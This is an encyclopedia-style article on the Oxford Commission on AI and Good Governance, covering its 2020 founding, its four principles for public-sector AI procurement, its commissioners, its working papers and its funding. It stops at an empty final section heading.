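# The Oxford Commission on AI and Good Governance: founding, mandate, commissioners and funding

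## Founding and mandate

The Oxford Commission on AI and Good Governance (OxCAIGG) was a temporary group of experts that advised governments on buying and using artificial intelligence in public services. The Oxford Internet Institute (OII), a University of Oxford department that studies the social science of the internet, convened it. The commission began work in July 2020 and published its final report, *AI in the Public Service*, in December 2021. According to that report, it produced seven research working papers and two opinion pieces, and held eight calls with outside experts and four round tables of commissioners and technical advisers. It also briefed senior policymakers and sent evidence to public agencies that had requested expert testimony.

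Philip Howard, a social scientist who studies how digital media affect politics, chaired the commission at its launch, when he was director of the Oxford Internet Institute (OII). According to the OII's staff page, *Professor Philip Howard*, he joined the institute in January 2016 and was its director from March 2018 to March 2021. His directorship ended nine months before the commission finished. In its release on the final report, *Political and civic action needed to ensure good governance* (2021), the OII named him as a commissioner and as head of its Programme on Democracy and Technology.

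### The occasion

In spring 2020, governments turned to technology companies for help against the coronavirus. Knodel (2021), in *Public Health, Big Tech, and Privacy*, recounts that in March the British government approached Google, Palantir, Amazon and others, while the European Commission asked telecoms operators for mobile location data. By the end of July, 48 countries had confirmed that they were using contact-tracing or other coronavirus tracking apps. That figure is better evidence of how quickly governments took up new software than of their use of AI, because apps on the Google and Apple platform used Bluetooth to detect which phones had been close together, which takes no machine learning. The commission's founders nevertheless counted contact tracing among the pandemic uses of AI, along with outbreak modelling and the enforcement of lockdowns.

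Two months before the launch, Howard published an article in the news outlet TechCrunch with Lisa-Maria Neudert, a doctoral student at the OII who became the commission's secretary. *AI can battle coronavirus, but privacy shouldn't be a casualty* (Howard and Neudert, 2020) described governments as "ill-prepared" to ensure that AI served democracy. Howard and Neudert doubted that regulators would write special rules during an emergency. As a stopgap, they proposed a pact under which public health researchers and public science agencies would eventually hold the data and algorithms of every AI application built for the crisis.

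Neudert and Howard also wrote the commission's launch paper, *Four Principles for Integrating AI & Good Governance* (2020), in which they argued that the rules for procurement (how a public body chooses and buys goods or services) no longer suited AI, and that guidance on its use in public service was underdeveloped. They were largely right, but some guidance did exist. On 8 June 2020, seven weeks before the launch, the British government's Office for AI had published *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020), which it described as the first of its kind. The office told departments to examine their data before approaching suppliers, to begin an impact assessment at the design stage and to avoid "black box" algorithms, whose results staff cannot explain. The World Economic Forum published *AI Procurement in a Box* (2020), a toolkit for public buyers in any country, the same month. Both publications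 were only weeks old when the commission launched, and the British guidelines were for central government departments, though other public bodies could choose to follow them.

### Launch and standing

The Oxford Commission on AI and Good Governance probably launched publicly on 28 July 2020. The OII's press release, *New Commission to Address AI and Good Governance in Public Policy* (2020), and Neudert and Howard's paper both bear that date, and the Global Government Forum's *Oxford University launches AI and good governance commission* (2020) followed on 29 July. The commission's own copy of the release (2020) is dated 27 July. The founders gave themselves eighteen months, until January 2022, and the OII announced the final report a few weeks early, on 13 December 2021.

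The Oxford Commission on AI and Good Governance was a university project. In its launch release, the Oxford Internet Institute (OII) said that Oxford University had formed the commission. The commissioners wrote in the final report that the university had "chartered" it, but did not explain what the charter was, and the OII's later release called the institute its convener. The commission had no government mandate and no power to bind anyone. Charitable foundations paid for it. Under a standing disclaimer, its opinions did not necessarily reflect those of the university or of individual commissioners.

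### Goals and mission

The Oxford Internet Institute gave the new body four goals:

- to investigate and analyse the difficulties that democratic governments face in putting AI to use;
- to identify best practices for evaluating and managing its risks and benefits in public administration;
- to determine which new policy guidelines, grounded in research, public agencies need in order to use AI and machine learning in policy decisions;
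- to recommend specific steps in research, practice and policy that would help government departments evaluate, procure and apply AI tools.

Neudert and Howard describe the mission in two more ways in their paper. According to the executive summary, the commission was to study the impact of AI tools already in government use, help policymakers and entrepreneurs with policy questions and design ideas, and guide policymaking so that AI would solve social problems instead of complicating them. According to the end of the paper, the commission's tasks were to advance research into a trustworthy role for AI in making and implementing policy, provide a "rapid response" capacity for officials at politically sensitive moments, and find policy options that strengthen democratic values.

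The commission's final report repeats the list from the executive summary almost unchanged but omits the other list. The commission's account of its eighteen months' work does not mention the rapid-response service, which was the most concrete promise in either list. The closest equivalent was the evidence the commission submitted when agencies asked for testimony.

Neudert and Howard acknowledged that the meaning of "good governance" varies with context, but offered a minimal definition, under which governance is good when public agencies can serve the public good efficiently, effectively and sustainably. This definition covers only performance and leaves out elections, rights and consent, so a competent agency in an authoritarian state could meet it. The democratic part of the mandate comes from the word "democratic", which appears in nearly every statement of purpose. On its website, the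 Oxford Commission on AI and Good Governance gave its goal as principles and practical recommendations "to ensure the democratic use of AI for good governance".

The focus on democracies also had a competitive motive. Neudert and Howard wrote that authoritarian regimes were already exploiting AI for political and economic gain, and that governments less concerned about privacy had used it against the coronavirus with some success. Democracies, meanwhile, were stuck in slow policy processes. The commission was meant to help them move faster without giving up their safeguards. However, it did not always mention this focus. Its home page referred to the challenges facing "governments around the world", and one of its commissioners was the dean of a law school in Beijing. The final report again focused specifically on democracies.

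### The four principles

The launch paper, a self-described thinkpiece, is based on four principles. They cover the design, purchase, installation and long-term use of AI systems.

*Inclusive design* is meant to counter bias. A system that learns from records will reproduce their gaps and injustices. Neudert and Howard give the example of a credit-limit algorithm that discriminates against women because credit systems have historically favoured men. They saw a related problem in the industry, which a handful of powerful companies dominated, centred on the United States and with mostly white and male leadership. They wanted agencies to check data for flaws, developers to build more diverse teams, and the public to be able to see how a system is designed.

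*Informed procurement* deals with the gap in knowledge between seller and buyer. Suppliers often keep their algorithms secret, and many governments lack the expertise to judge them anyway. Neudert and Howard held that an agency should not buy a system until it understands where the data came from, what the model produces and how the supplier is governed.

*Purposeful implementation* concerns what happens once the agency has the system. A new tool has to work with old databases, and staff need training. Dividing decisions between officials and machines is harder. Neudert and Howard found little guidance on when a system may act alone or what to do when its output conflicts with an official's judgment. They also found little evidence on how automated decisions compare with human ones.

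*Persistent accountability* addresses the opacity of AI systems and the fact that they change after purchase. It means that agencies should keep evaluating a system for as long as they use it. The paper's suggestions include external audits, activity logs and a duty to disclose major updates and security breaches. Neudert and Howard also proposed explaining each tool at two levels, so that anyone who operates it understands its basic functions and technical experts in government understand it in more depth.

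The discussion of each principle ends with open questions, such as what an audit of social impact would look like. In July 2020 the four principles were a research agenda, and officials could not yet have used them as a manual.

An example shows how they fit together. The council and figures are invented, but the paper does list fraud detection among the uses of AI in social services. Suppose a council pays benefits to 20,000 households, of which 200 claim fraudulently. A supplier offers a system that catches 80% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It will flag 160 fraudulent households and 990 honest ones, so about six in seven of the flagged households will have done nothing wrong.

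Inclusive design would have the council ask what data the system learned from. If investigators spent years concentrating on one housing estate, the records will show more fraud there partly because they looked harder, and the system will direct them there again. Informed procurement means knowing which figures to ask for. A brochure might give only the 80%, and a buyer who does not ask for the rate of false alarms will not learn that 990 honest households would be flagged. Purposeful implementation would have the council decide what happens after a household is flagged. If payment stops automatically, those 990 households lose their income. If a caseworker reviews the file first, the harm is much smaller, but someone must have time to read 1,150 files. Persistent accountability would have the council compare the flags with investigators' findings a year later, check whether the errors fell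 more heavily on one group, and make sure that households could learn why the system had flagged them.

### How the wording shifted

By the end of 2021, the commission was using two versions of its principles in its final report. The executive summary and a passage in the recommendations keep the 2020 terms, but Section 3, which formally sets out the principles, uses different ones.

| Stage | Launch paper, 2020 | Final report, executive summary | Final report, section 3 |
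|---|---|---|---|
| Design | inclusive | inclusive | inclusive |
| Procurement | informed | guided by an informed public agency | transparent |
| Implementation | purposeful | purposeful | informed |
| Accountability | persistent | persistent | no adjective |

The commissioners gave no reason for the change. Taken literally, it matters, because the council in the example could publish its whole contract without understanding what it had bought, or understand the system and keep the terms secret. A system can also be developed openly and still work badly. Weeks after the launch, there was a public uproar over the algorithm that Ofqual, the exam regulator in England, had used to set A-level grades, the main school-leaving results. Commissioner Julian King raised the case in an interview, the Portulans Institute's *Better Governance for Disruptive Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The write-up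 cites an analysis by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, which found that Ofqual had developed the system mostly transparently but that its accuracy was poor.

The headings changed more from the old principles than the text under them did. The commissioners asked for an assessment of risks and benefits under "transparent" procurement, though in 2020 this had been part of "informed" procurement. They asked for staff training under "informed" implementation, as before. The new headings are more likely the result of loose drafting than of a change of mind. Inclusive design kept its name but changed more in substance. In the launch paper it meant that the public should see how systems are designed, while in section 3 it means that tools should draw on the experience of public sector experts.

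### Another list of principles?

The commissioners wrote in section 3 that they did not intend to add to the growing body of high-level mandates for AI, and in their foreword that they had tried to move past principles, "of which there are already many lists". Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found 84 such lists in *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Principles are no guarantee of ethical AI, says Oxford ethicist* (November 2019) publicised a paper by its research fellow Brent Mittelstadt, who argued that principles work in medicine because doctors belong to a heavily regulated profession and feel a duty to their patients. He said that AI developers often put commercial interests first, and that broad principles may be too vague to guide them.

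Yet the commission did write a list, proposing "a foundational set of principles" in the introduction to its final report. Near the end of the report, it again gave the development of principles as part of its goal. Much of the list was familiar from the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues sorted by theme. Justice and fairness, a theme that covers inclusion, bias and diversity, appeared in 68 of them. Transparency appeared in 73, and responsibility, which includes accountability, in 60.

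The commission has a better claim to novelty in its intended audience, the public sector. Only 10 of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues reviewed were written specifically for the public sector, and neither procurement nor implementation is among the eleven themes they identified. A list covering how public agencies buy and run AI systems was unusual in 2020, but the commission's was not the first. In June of that year, the Office for AI's guidelines had covered the same stages in more practical detail, including diverse teams, biased data, staff training and testing over a system's lifetime. Those guidelines were for British departments, however, while the commission was writing for democracies in general.

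## Commissioners, staff and researchers

Ten commissioners issued the final report in their own name. A small group around Philip Howard at the Oxford Internet Institute (OII) ran the project. Eleven people wrote the seven working papers, and Howard was the only commissioner among them.

| Commissioner | Post at the launch, July 2020 | Post in the final report, December 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Yuichiro Anzai | Chair of Japan's Council for Artificial Intelligence Strategy | Senior adviser, Japan Society for the Promotion of Science; executive adviser, Keio University |
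| Rumman Chowdhury | Not listed | Director of the machine learning ethics team, Twitter |
| Tom Fletcher | Founder, Foundation for Opportunity; visiting professor, New York University | Principal of Hertford College, Oxford |
| Wendy Hall | Professor of computer science, Southampton; chair of the Ada Lovelace Institute | Same |
| Philip Howard | Director of the OII | Professor of internet studies, Oxford; director of the Programme on Democracy and Technology |
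| Julian King | Former European commissioner for the Security Union | Same |
| Safiya Noble | Associate professor, University of California, Los Angeles | Same |
| Howard Rosen | Solicitor; former president, Council of British Chambers of Commerce in Europe | Principal, Howard Rosen Solicitors |
| Weixing Shen | Dean of the law school, Tsinghua University, Beijing | Same |
| Joanna Shields | Chief executive, BenevolentAI | Same |

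The Oxford Internet Institute named nine of the commissioners at the launch. Chowdhury first appears in the lists from December 2021, so she joined between the launch and then. The OECD's profile *Rumman Chowdhury* includes the commission among her boards but gives no dates.

### Where they came from

The commissioners were only partly "drawn from around the world", as they described themselves in the foreword to the final report. According to the posts listed in December 2021, four of them worked in Britain (Fletcher, Hall, Howard and Shields), two for an American university or company (Noble and Chowdhury), one in Japan and one in China. Rosen ran two companies in Switzerland. King listed no current post, but he had been a British diplomat and the last British official with a portfolio in the European Commission. Five of the ten commissioners held British honours. None of the listed posts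 was in Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

This gap matters because the commissioners were advising countries in those regions. They proposed an international research panel, which they expected to be critical for governments that lack their own expert engineers and social researchers. They also criticised the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental forum, as "a fairly exclusive group" without enough members from the Global South. The commission itself had too few members from the Global South, although it included one from China, which the commissioners thought was too detached from the international discussion.

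Five of the commissioners were academics (Anzai, Hall, Howard, Noble and Shen), two were former diplomats (Fletcher and King), two worked for technology companies, and Rosen was a commercial lawyer. Shields had also been the British minister for internet safety and security. The group was strong on ethics, law and diplomacy but weaker on procurement, since none of the ten biographies mentions buying software for a public agency.

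Chowdhury led the Twitter team responsible for the ethics, transparency and accountability of the company's machine learning. The commission's second working paper, in October 2020, had cited a news story about Twitter's photo preview, which appeared to favour white faces over black ones, as an example of bias. Shields ran BenevolentAI, which uses AI to look for new drugs. Both companies had a stake in how strictly governments would regulate AI, though neither was an obvious supplier of software to benefits offices.

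### What they thought of AI in government

Seven of the nine original commissioners gave statements for the Oxford Internet Institute's launch release; Anzai and Hall did not. Shields called AI a useful ally of human intelligence, provided people remained accountable for decisions. Rosen thought AI could increase confidence in government by handling complex matters and eliminating human error. He also asked at what point it might become "suffocating", and whether machines could make decisions with discretion and humanity without being influenced by society's biases.

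Noble, whose book *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) is about how search engines reinforce racism, was much less willing to assume that governments should use these systems. She said that many AI products came at the public's expense, especially that of vulnerable and oppressed people, and that it was "not a foregone conclusion" that any of these technologies should persist indefinitely. An agency that shared Rosen's view would test a fraud-detection system for bias and try to correct it, while one that shared Noble's would also have to decide in advance what would make it switch the system off.

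King saw less room for refusal, concluding in an interview with the Portulans Institute a month after the launch that change was unavoidable and already under way. He wanted civil society groups to help design, run and independently evaluate AI systems, and said that governments could not deliver public goods otherwise. He said companies had long been able to set the terms for governing AI and acted as "gatekeepers" of both their data and independent scrutiny. Even so, he expected governments to compromise with them, and preferred a variety of flexible arrangements to holding out for an ideal one.

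Fletcher and Shen treated AI as an international matter. Fletcher called it the next frontline for diplomacy, where the rules had to catch up with the technology. Shen hoped the commission would establish a common basis for making AI "safe, controllable and accountable", and ended by hoping for "a community with a shared future for mankind", a stock phrase of Chinese foreign policy. King and Howard spoke of fundamental rights, and Rosen spoke of democratic accountability. Shen mentioned neither, although the commission's stated goals were about democratic governments. The final report records no dissent and does not explain how the commissioners settled their differences.

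### Staff, meetings and output

Lisa-Maria Neudert, the commission's secretary, was also a researcher on Howard's Computational Propaganda Project, as his programme was then known. Flora Seddon coordinated the commission's activities throughout its eighteen months. According to the Programme on Democracy & Technology's *Flora Seddon*, she was the programme's administrator and supported the commission along with Howard's other projects. The commission therefore probably ran as a project within his programme rather than as an organisation with its own office. In the final report, the commissioners also thanked Bruno Selun and his team at Kumquat for help with digital consultations, and eleven other people whose roles they did not describe.

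Howard had more influence over the work than any other commissioner. He chaired the commission at its launch, headed the programme that employed its staff, and co-wrote two of the seven working papers. The other commissioners met with technical advisers at four round tables in eighteen months, so they probably had little part in the daily research.

The Oxford Commission on AI and Good Governance did not identify its two opinion pieces or name the participants in its eight calls with experts from industry, civil society and the public sector. Its seven working papers include the launch paper. The second paper is numbered 2020.10, but the commission's list has no papers numbered 2020.2 to 2020.9, so the "10" probably stands for October.

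Doctoral students did much of the research. Neudert was the lead author of the second paper, and two other OII students, Godofredo Ramizo and Yung Au, each wrote a paper alone.

### Public attitudes

In *Global Attitudes Towards AI, Machine Learning & Automated Decision Making*, Neudert, Knuutila and Howard (2020) examined whether people around the world expected AI to do more good or harm. They used the World Risk Poll, for which the polling company Gallup and the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a safety charity, surveyed 154,195 people in 142 countries between May 2019 and January 2020. Asked whether machines or robots that can think and make decisions would mostly help or mostly harm people in the next twenty years, 40% of respondents worldwide said mostly help and 30% said mostly harm, but answers differed widely between regions.

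| Region | Mostly harm (%) | Mostly help (%) | Do not know (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America and Caribbean | 49 | 26 | 6 |
| North America | 47 | 41 | 0 |
| Europe | 43 | 38 | 5 |
| Central Asia | 34 | 36 | 13 |
| Middle East | 33 | 38 | 10 |
| South Asia | 33 | 31 | 19 |
| Africa | 31 | 41 | 12 |
| Southeast Asia | 25 | 37 | 17 |
| East Asia | 11 | 59 | 18 |

Neudert and colleagues weighted each country by its population, so the East Asian result mostly reflects China, where 9% expected AI to cause harm and 59% expected it to help. Executives and officials in business and government were the most optimistic occupational group, with 47% expecting AI to mostly help, compared with 35% of manufacturing and service workers. The people most likely to approve an AI system may therefore think better of it than many of the people affected by its decisions.

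The poll is weaker evidence about AI in public services. The question did not mention government, and the interviews ended before the appearance of the pandemic apps that prompted the commission's founding. Yet the Oxford Internet Institute's *Global public opinion split on benefits of AI, finds new Oxford study* (2020) presented the North American figure as worry about the "use of AI in public life". North America also had the lowest response rate of any region, a median of 6%, compared with 80% in Middle and Western Africa. Gallup's weighting can correct for age and sex, but not for any difference in views on technology between people who answer surveys and people who don't.

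### Buying and running the systems

Two papers from April 2021 dealt with the practical side of the commission's mandate. In *Practical Lessons for Government AI Projects*, Ramizo (2021) examined how officials can make AI projects succeed, drawing on "smart city" schemes, which use data and software to manage urban life. He reviewed 103 sources and interviewed three officials, from Hong Kong, Malaysia and Singapore, according to BigDATAwire's *Oxford Researchers Propose Framework for Governmental AI Projects* (2021).

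Ramizo sorted projects by how much money, expertise and political continuity they have, and by whether their failure would damage a core function of government or a critical national interest:

- A *reformer* project has ample resources and an important purpose. South Korea's Songdo, a new city on reclaimed land, is his example. The risk is that it becomes too big to abandon, and Songdo continued to receive money despite disappointing occupancy.
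- A *steward* project has ample resources but a less important purpose, such as Hong Kong's supply of city data to private companies.
- An *aspirant* project is important but short of resources. The Philippine government planned New Clark City partly as a backup seat of government, but needed private funders for at least 60% of the cost.
- An *adventurer* project has few resources and a minor purpose, such as smart street lights in New Delhi.

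Aspirant projects are the most exposed to lock-in, where a government cannot change supplier without paying heavily, even if the system performs badly, because the system does not work with any other supplier's. Ramizo recommended requiring standard technologies in the contract. His interviewees also suggested sharing a blacklist of poor suppliers across government and combining several agencies' orders to get a better price. Malaysia's digital agency ran long pilots and introduced systems piece by piece, so that each old service stayed in place until the new one worked.

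Sometimes the best choice is not to buy AI. Jakarta, for example, mapped its floods with free software and residents' tweets instead of expensive sensors. This advice is useful to poorer governments, but Ramizo took it from published sources. The agencies he interviewed all had long experience with digital projects and were describing their own methods.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Local Government*, Vogl (2021) examined why British councils struggle with AI. He reviewed academic studies, official and think-tank reports and journalism, and estimated that about a fifth to a quarter of councils were using some form of AI in 2020, though he warned that the data were incomplete. He found that the main obstacles were poor data, badly defined problems, and suppliers who did not know the council or its residents. He also found that in-house expertise, cooperation between councils and openness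 about projects helped.

His best example is a London pilot to find houses in multiple occupation, where several households share a property, so that inspectors could decide which to visit first. The records had inconsistent addresses and often no common identifier for a building. One borough knew of only about thirty such houses, too few for a system to learn from, and the first attempt, which used a supplier's product, failed. Data scientists at one of the councils then built their own model and got much better results because housing staff used their knowledge to help choose the data.

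Vogl also found signs that suppliers were gaining bargaining power. Between 2013/14 and 2019/20, council spending through the Digital Marketplace, a government purchasing website, rose from £8.4 million to £143.6 million, and the share going to large companies rose from 25% to 58%. These figures cover digital services in general, so they are only indirect evidence about AI.

The two papers disagree on how much a buyer needs to see of a supplier's AI system. Vogl wanted contracts to require openness about a model's specifications, so that councils could check its consistency and fairness. Ramizo wrote that demanding to see a supplier's algorithm might not be productive, and that governments should make suppliers justify the data they collect. The commissioners leaned towards openness in their final report. They said AI decisions must be transparent and avoid "black box" outcomes, but did not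 discuss the disagreement.

### Rights, surveillance and standards

Nyabola (2021), a writer and researcher based in Nairobi rather than Oxford, wrote the commission's only paper on an African country, *Old Cracks, New Tech*. She asked what AI might do in a society with deep ethnic and class divisions. She examined the July 2019 report of a Kenyan government task force on AI and blockchain (a shared digital ledger that many parties can check) and several uses of AI in farming, education and health.

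The task force hoped that the two technologies would reduce corruption and make government more efficient. By May 2021, the government had begun to carry out only one of the task force's recommendations, a single identity database known as the Huduma Number. It planned to collect biometric data from every resident over six and threatened to deny services to people who did not register. Members of minority groups sued, fearing that the database would carry over discrimination from the existing identity system. The government had to suspend the scheme and hurriedly pass a data protection law. Nyabola concluded that AI could deepen such divisions, and that Kenya needed stronger laws before using it widely in public services. She was more favourable to industrial and agricultural uses that do not affect people's political or social rights.

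The Huduma Number was a database, not an AI system, so the case is better evidence of how the state introduces technology than of what AI does. Nyabola acknowledged that Kenya had no significant public uses of AI with measurable outcomes. The commissioners overstated her paper in the final report, where they wrote that she had evaluated the success of Kenya's AI policy.

In *Surveillance as a Service*, Au (2021) studied the European companies that sell AI-assisted mass surveillance to governments around the world. She covered face recognition, speech recognition, and the analysis and "nudging" of behaviour. She used "surveillance as a service" to mean systems that a supplier continually maintains and updates and that customers can operate without technical knowledge. Part of the appeal is that buyers need not understand the product, which is nearly the opposite of the commission's principle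 of informed procurement.

Au relied on reports by campaign groups and journalists, leaked documents and companies' own publicity, and said her examples were not necessarily representative. One example is the French company IDEMIA, which had served governments in Bangladesh, China, Kenya, the United States and elsewhere, and whose face recognition algorithms had shown racial and gender bias. Another is the Dutch company Noldus, which sells software that infers emotions from faces. Noldus says its products are for behavioural research, not surveillance, but critics dispute that anyone can reliably read emotions from a face.

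Au's category of behavioural analysis is very broad. Her examples included Cambridge Analytica, the political data company, and the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that Vogl had listed among successful partners for local councils. Au called for tighter regulation of the industry, including bans on the most harmful technologies and moratoriums on sales. Her paper came closest of the later papers to Noble's position at the launch. It appeared on 17 November 2021, less than four weeks before the OII announced the final report. The commissioners' three recommendations included neither a ban nor a moratorium.

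The last of the seven working papers, *Harmonising Artificial Intelligence* (2021) by Mark McFadden, Kate Jones, Emily Taylor and Georgia Osborn, analysed the role of technical standards in the European Union's draft AI law. As the Oxford Commission summarised it, a high-risk system that met certain European standards would be presumed to comply with the law. Companies would have a strong reason to follow those standards, because the law's requirements were complex and onerous. The organisations that write them would therefore have considerable influence over what the law meant in practice. McFadden and colleagues found that the European Commission's goals would be hard to reconcile with the economic interests involved and with the established standards organisations. The commissioners put the difficulty of setting standards first among the challenges they drew from the research.

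## Funding and independence

Five charitable funders supported the commission, but it never disclosed how much any of them gave. In the July 2020 launch paper, Neudert and Howard thanked the Ford Foundation, a large American foundation originally funded by car-industry money, and the Open Society Foundations, the grant-making network of the financier George Soros. In its final report, the commission also thanked the Adessium Foundation, a Dutch family foundation; Civitates, a fund in which European foundations pool their money to support democracy; and Luminate, the philanthropic organisation of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam.

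The commission's publications acknowledged more funders late in its work. Ramizo and Vogl thanked only Ford and Open Society in April 2021. Au also thanked Adessium and Luminate that November, and Civitates first appeared in the final report. The commission did not explain the additions.

### The programme's grants

The only published amounts are for Philip Howard's research programme as a whole. The Programme on Democracy and Technology's *Funding Partners* page lists its grants, and all five of the commission's funders are among the donors. These are their grants that overlapped with the commission's eighteen months:

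| Funder | Amount | Dates | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Foundation | $300,000 | 2019–2021 | Core support; auditing social media platforms and explaining the role of algorithms in public life |
| Ford Foundation | $300,000 | 2021–2023 | Core support; disinformation, and how algorithms and machine learning worsen inequality or extend state surveillance |
| Open Society Foundations | $200,000 | 2019–2021 | Tracking misinformation campaigns, building research tools, advising public agencies and journalists |
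| Civitates | €175,800 | 2019–2021 | Studying influence campaigns and faked video, advising European institutions |
| Adessium Foundation | €620,000 | 2018–2022 | Studying online manipulation around European elections, engaging with policymakers |
| Luminate | $1,030,627 | 2018–2022 | Tracking trends, responding quickly to new opportunities, advising policymakers and civil society |

Core support is money for a programme's general work, which the recipient can spend without tying it to one project.

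The Ford Foundation's records match the programme's figures and give exact months. According to *Core support for the Oxford Internet Institute’s Computational Propaganda Project*, the first of the two grants ran from September 2019 to August 2021, so it covered the commission's first thirteen months. *Core support for the Programme on Democracy and Technology at Oxford University* dates the start of the second to October 2021, so it covered roughly the commission's last ten weeks. An earlier Ford Foundation grant of $500,000 ended in October 2019, nine months before the launch.

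The Luminate figure is less certain. The *Oxford Internet Institute* entry in the Civic Tech Field Guide, an online directory, lists two Luminate grants to the institute, of $999,127 in 2018 and $500,000 in 2019. They total about $1.5 million, nearly 50% more than the programme's figure. The programme is the better source because it received the money, and the directory also wrongly dates the institute's founding to 2019 instead of 2001.

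### How the money probably reached the commission

The programme's wider grants probably paid for at least part of the commission. Several facts support this, but no published document confirms it.

Every funder that the commission thanked was already supporting the programme, and every grant in the table overlapped with the commission's work. The same people also ran both bodies. Howard is the named researcher on all six grants, and Flora Seddon worked for both bodies. Lisa-Maria Neudert's biography in the launch paper shows that she helped lead the programme's Civitates-funded research on Europe while she was the commission's secretary. If the programme's grants paid these people's salaries, the commission could have used their time without a grant of its own. The programme also lists the commission's publications among its own research.

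Some of the grants had purposes broad enough to include a commission advising governments on AI, even though the programme's main subject was the manipulation of public opinion online. Open Society's money was partly for regular advice to public agencies, and Luminate's was partly for independent research and advice to policymakers.

The commission was probably also cheap to run, since much of its research, such as the poll analysis by Neudert and colleagues, drew on existing material. It had some outside costs, because it commissioned Nyabola's paper on Kenya, and McFadden and colleagues worked for a separate organisation, Oxford Information Labs. It published no fees for either paper. In the final report, the commissioners wrote that the commission had "funded and produced" all seven working papers, so it evidently had some money to allocate, which could have been a share of the programme's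 grants or a grant of its own.

The case has weaknesses, though, because none of the grant descriptions names the commission and most are about disinformation, which is a different problem from how a council should buy software. Luminate describes its Oxford grant as support for the Computational Propaganda Programme, which studied how algorithms and automation affect politics. The second Ford grant is the closest match in subject because the programme's description of it includes machine learning and state surveillance, but Ford's own title for the grant mentions only disinformation and propaganda.

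The second Ford grant can have paid for little of Au's paper on the surveillance industry, although the paper would fit the programme's broader description well. The paper appeared less than seven weeks after the grant began, and its ethics approval number contains "19", which probably means the university approved the research in 2019.

The commission thanked five of the programme's funders but not three others from the same period: the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation ($750,000, 2018–2021), Craig Newmark Philanthropies ($200,000, 2020–2021) and the Fondation Nicolas Puech (£150,000, 2019–2021). Hewlett's and Newmark's grants were mainly for work on the United States, which may explain their omission. Puech's omission is harder to explain, because its grant was for research on technology and public life and for engagement with policymakers, and would have suited the commission at least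 as well as the grants from the five funders it thanked.

The commission therefore seems to have had a specific reason for thanking those five. They may have agreed that it could use part of their existing grants, or they may have made separate grants that the programme's page does not list. Adessium and Luminate were added to the acknowledgements in November 2021, which fits either explanation. Their grants to the programme had begun in 2018, so no new grant on the list matches the additions. The commission may have turned to them when the first Ford grant ran out that August, since both had grants running into 2022, but it is equally possible that someone corrected an incomplete acknowledgement.

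Adding up the grants in the table would not give the commission's budget, because they are in two currencies, cover different periods and supported a whole research programme. For a sense of scale, the first Ford grant would have provided $12,500 a month if spread evenly over its 24 months, and the commission could have received anything from none to all of that. A grant letter or the university's accounts could show the commission's share.

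### Independence from funders

The commission's standing disclaimer attributed all opinions to the commission and not to its funders, the university or individual commissioners. Until the final report, however, the wording was "our founders" instead of "our funders", so the disclaimer did not literally mention the funders. This was almost certainly a typing mistake, and it appears in the launch paper, on the commission's *About* page and in Au's paper of November 2021.

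Even in its corrected form, the disclaimer establishes only who was responsible for the opinions, not whether funders helped choose the subjects or the commissioners, or whether they saw drafts. It is also a little odd that the disclaimer left each commissioner free to disagree with the contents, since the commissioners signed the foreword to the final report and based its proposals partly on "our views as commissioners".

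The funders had their own aims. According to the Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative*, Open Society, Ford and the Omidyar Network, from which Luminate had grown, later joined seven other philanthropies in promoting the responsible use of AI in the public interest. Luminate also funded the Partnership on AI, which brings technology companies together with academics and civil society groups. The commission's recommendations had similar aims, but this is weak evidence that the funders influenced them, because foundations usually support people who already share their aims. No published criticism of the commission's funding has been found.

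### Independence from technology companies

None of the five named funders is a technology company. This matters because the commission advised governments on dealing with such companies, and its researchers had warned that suppliers often had the stronger bargaining position. The commission still had ties to the industry through Luminate, whose money came from the founder of eBay, and through two commissioners who held posts at technology companies.

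Howard's programme had also accepted $210,000 from Microsoft in 2018. Microsoft sells software and computing services to governments, so it had a more direct interest in public procurement than Twitter, where one of the commissioners worked. There is no evidence that the donation reached the commission, which began two years later and never thanked the company. But the programme describes the donation and Adessium's grant in almost the same words, as funding for research on online manipulation around elections and for a policy programme that would increase its influence on policymakers. If Adessium's money could have supported the commission under that description, so could Microsoft's. The programme gives only the year of the donation, so it is unclear whether any of the money was left by 2020.

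Howard had close contact with the industry before the commission began. *Addressing the Harms of Computational Propaganda on Democracy*, a case study for REF 2021, Britain's national assessment of university research, describes three closed workshops he convened in Oxford between March 2018 and February 2020, where British and European officials met senior staff from Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter. A British official credited him with bringing together the right people for "difficult conversations about the behaviour of the firms". Howard had also argued in 2017 that the heads of the main American social media companies should have to testify before Congress.

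The case study was meant to show the value of Howard's research, so it is a favourable account. It is still hard to reconcile with the idea that he avoided confronting the companies. But the workshops covered disinformation and social media regulation, so they are poor evidence of how he would have treated a company selling AI to a government.

### Howard's own disclosure

Howard says on the Oxford Internet Institute's staff page that public science agencies in the European Union, Britain and the United States have been the main supporters of his work over the past five years. He also acknowledges philanthropic support from Adessium, Ford, the Omidyar Network and Hewlett. He does not mention Open Society, Civitates or Microsoft, although all three appear on his programme's list.

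The statement is undated, which makes the omissions harder to judge. It mentions the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the British government created in February 2023, so at least part of it was written after that. By then the Microsoft donation was about five years old and may have fallen outside the period the statement covers. Timing is a less convincing explanation for the omission of Open Society and Civitates. Their grants ran from 2019 to 2021 and Hewlett's ran from 2018 to 2021, so almost any five-year period that included Hewlett's grant would include theirs. Hewlett may have made a later grant, or Howard may have left some funders out.

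Howard's description of public agencies as his main supporters also does not match the programme's list well. Two grants from the European Research Council, the European Union's funder of basic research, totalled about €2.1 million. The listed foundation grants, from 2017 onwards, total about $3.4 million, €800,000 and £150,000. The larger European grant ended in 2020, so foundations provided nearly all the listed money from outside the university for most of the commission's existence. Howard may have held public grants that the programme does not list, and his statement may cover a different period. For the period of the commission, however, the programme's list is more informative.

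Howard also discloses that he co-founded Pattrn.AI, a company that grew out of the university, and that he advises public agencies through it. The commission was encouraging governments' interest in expert advice on technology, which could benefit such a company. He does not say when the company was founded, so it is unclear from his disclosure whether he had a stake in it while the commission was at work.

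## The final report, the end of the commission and what followed

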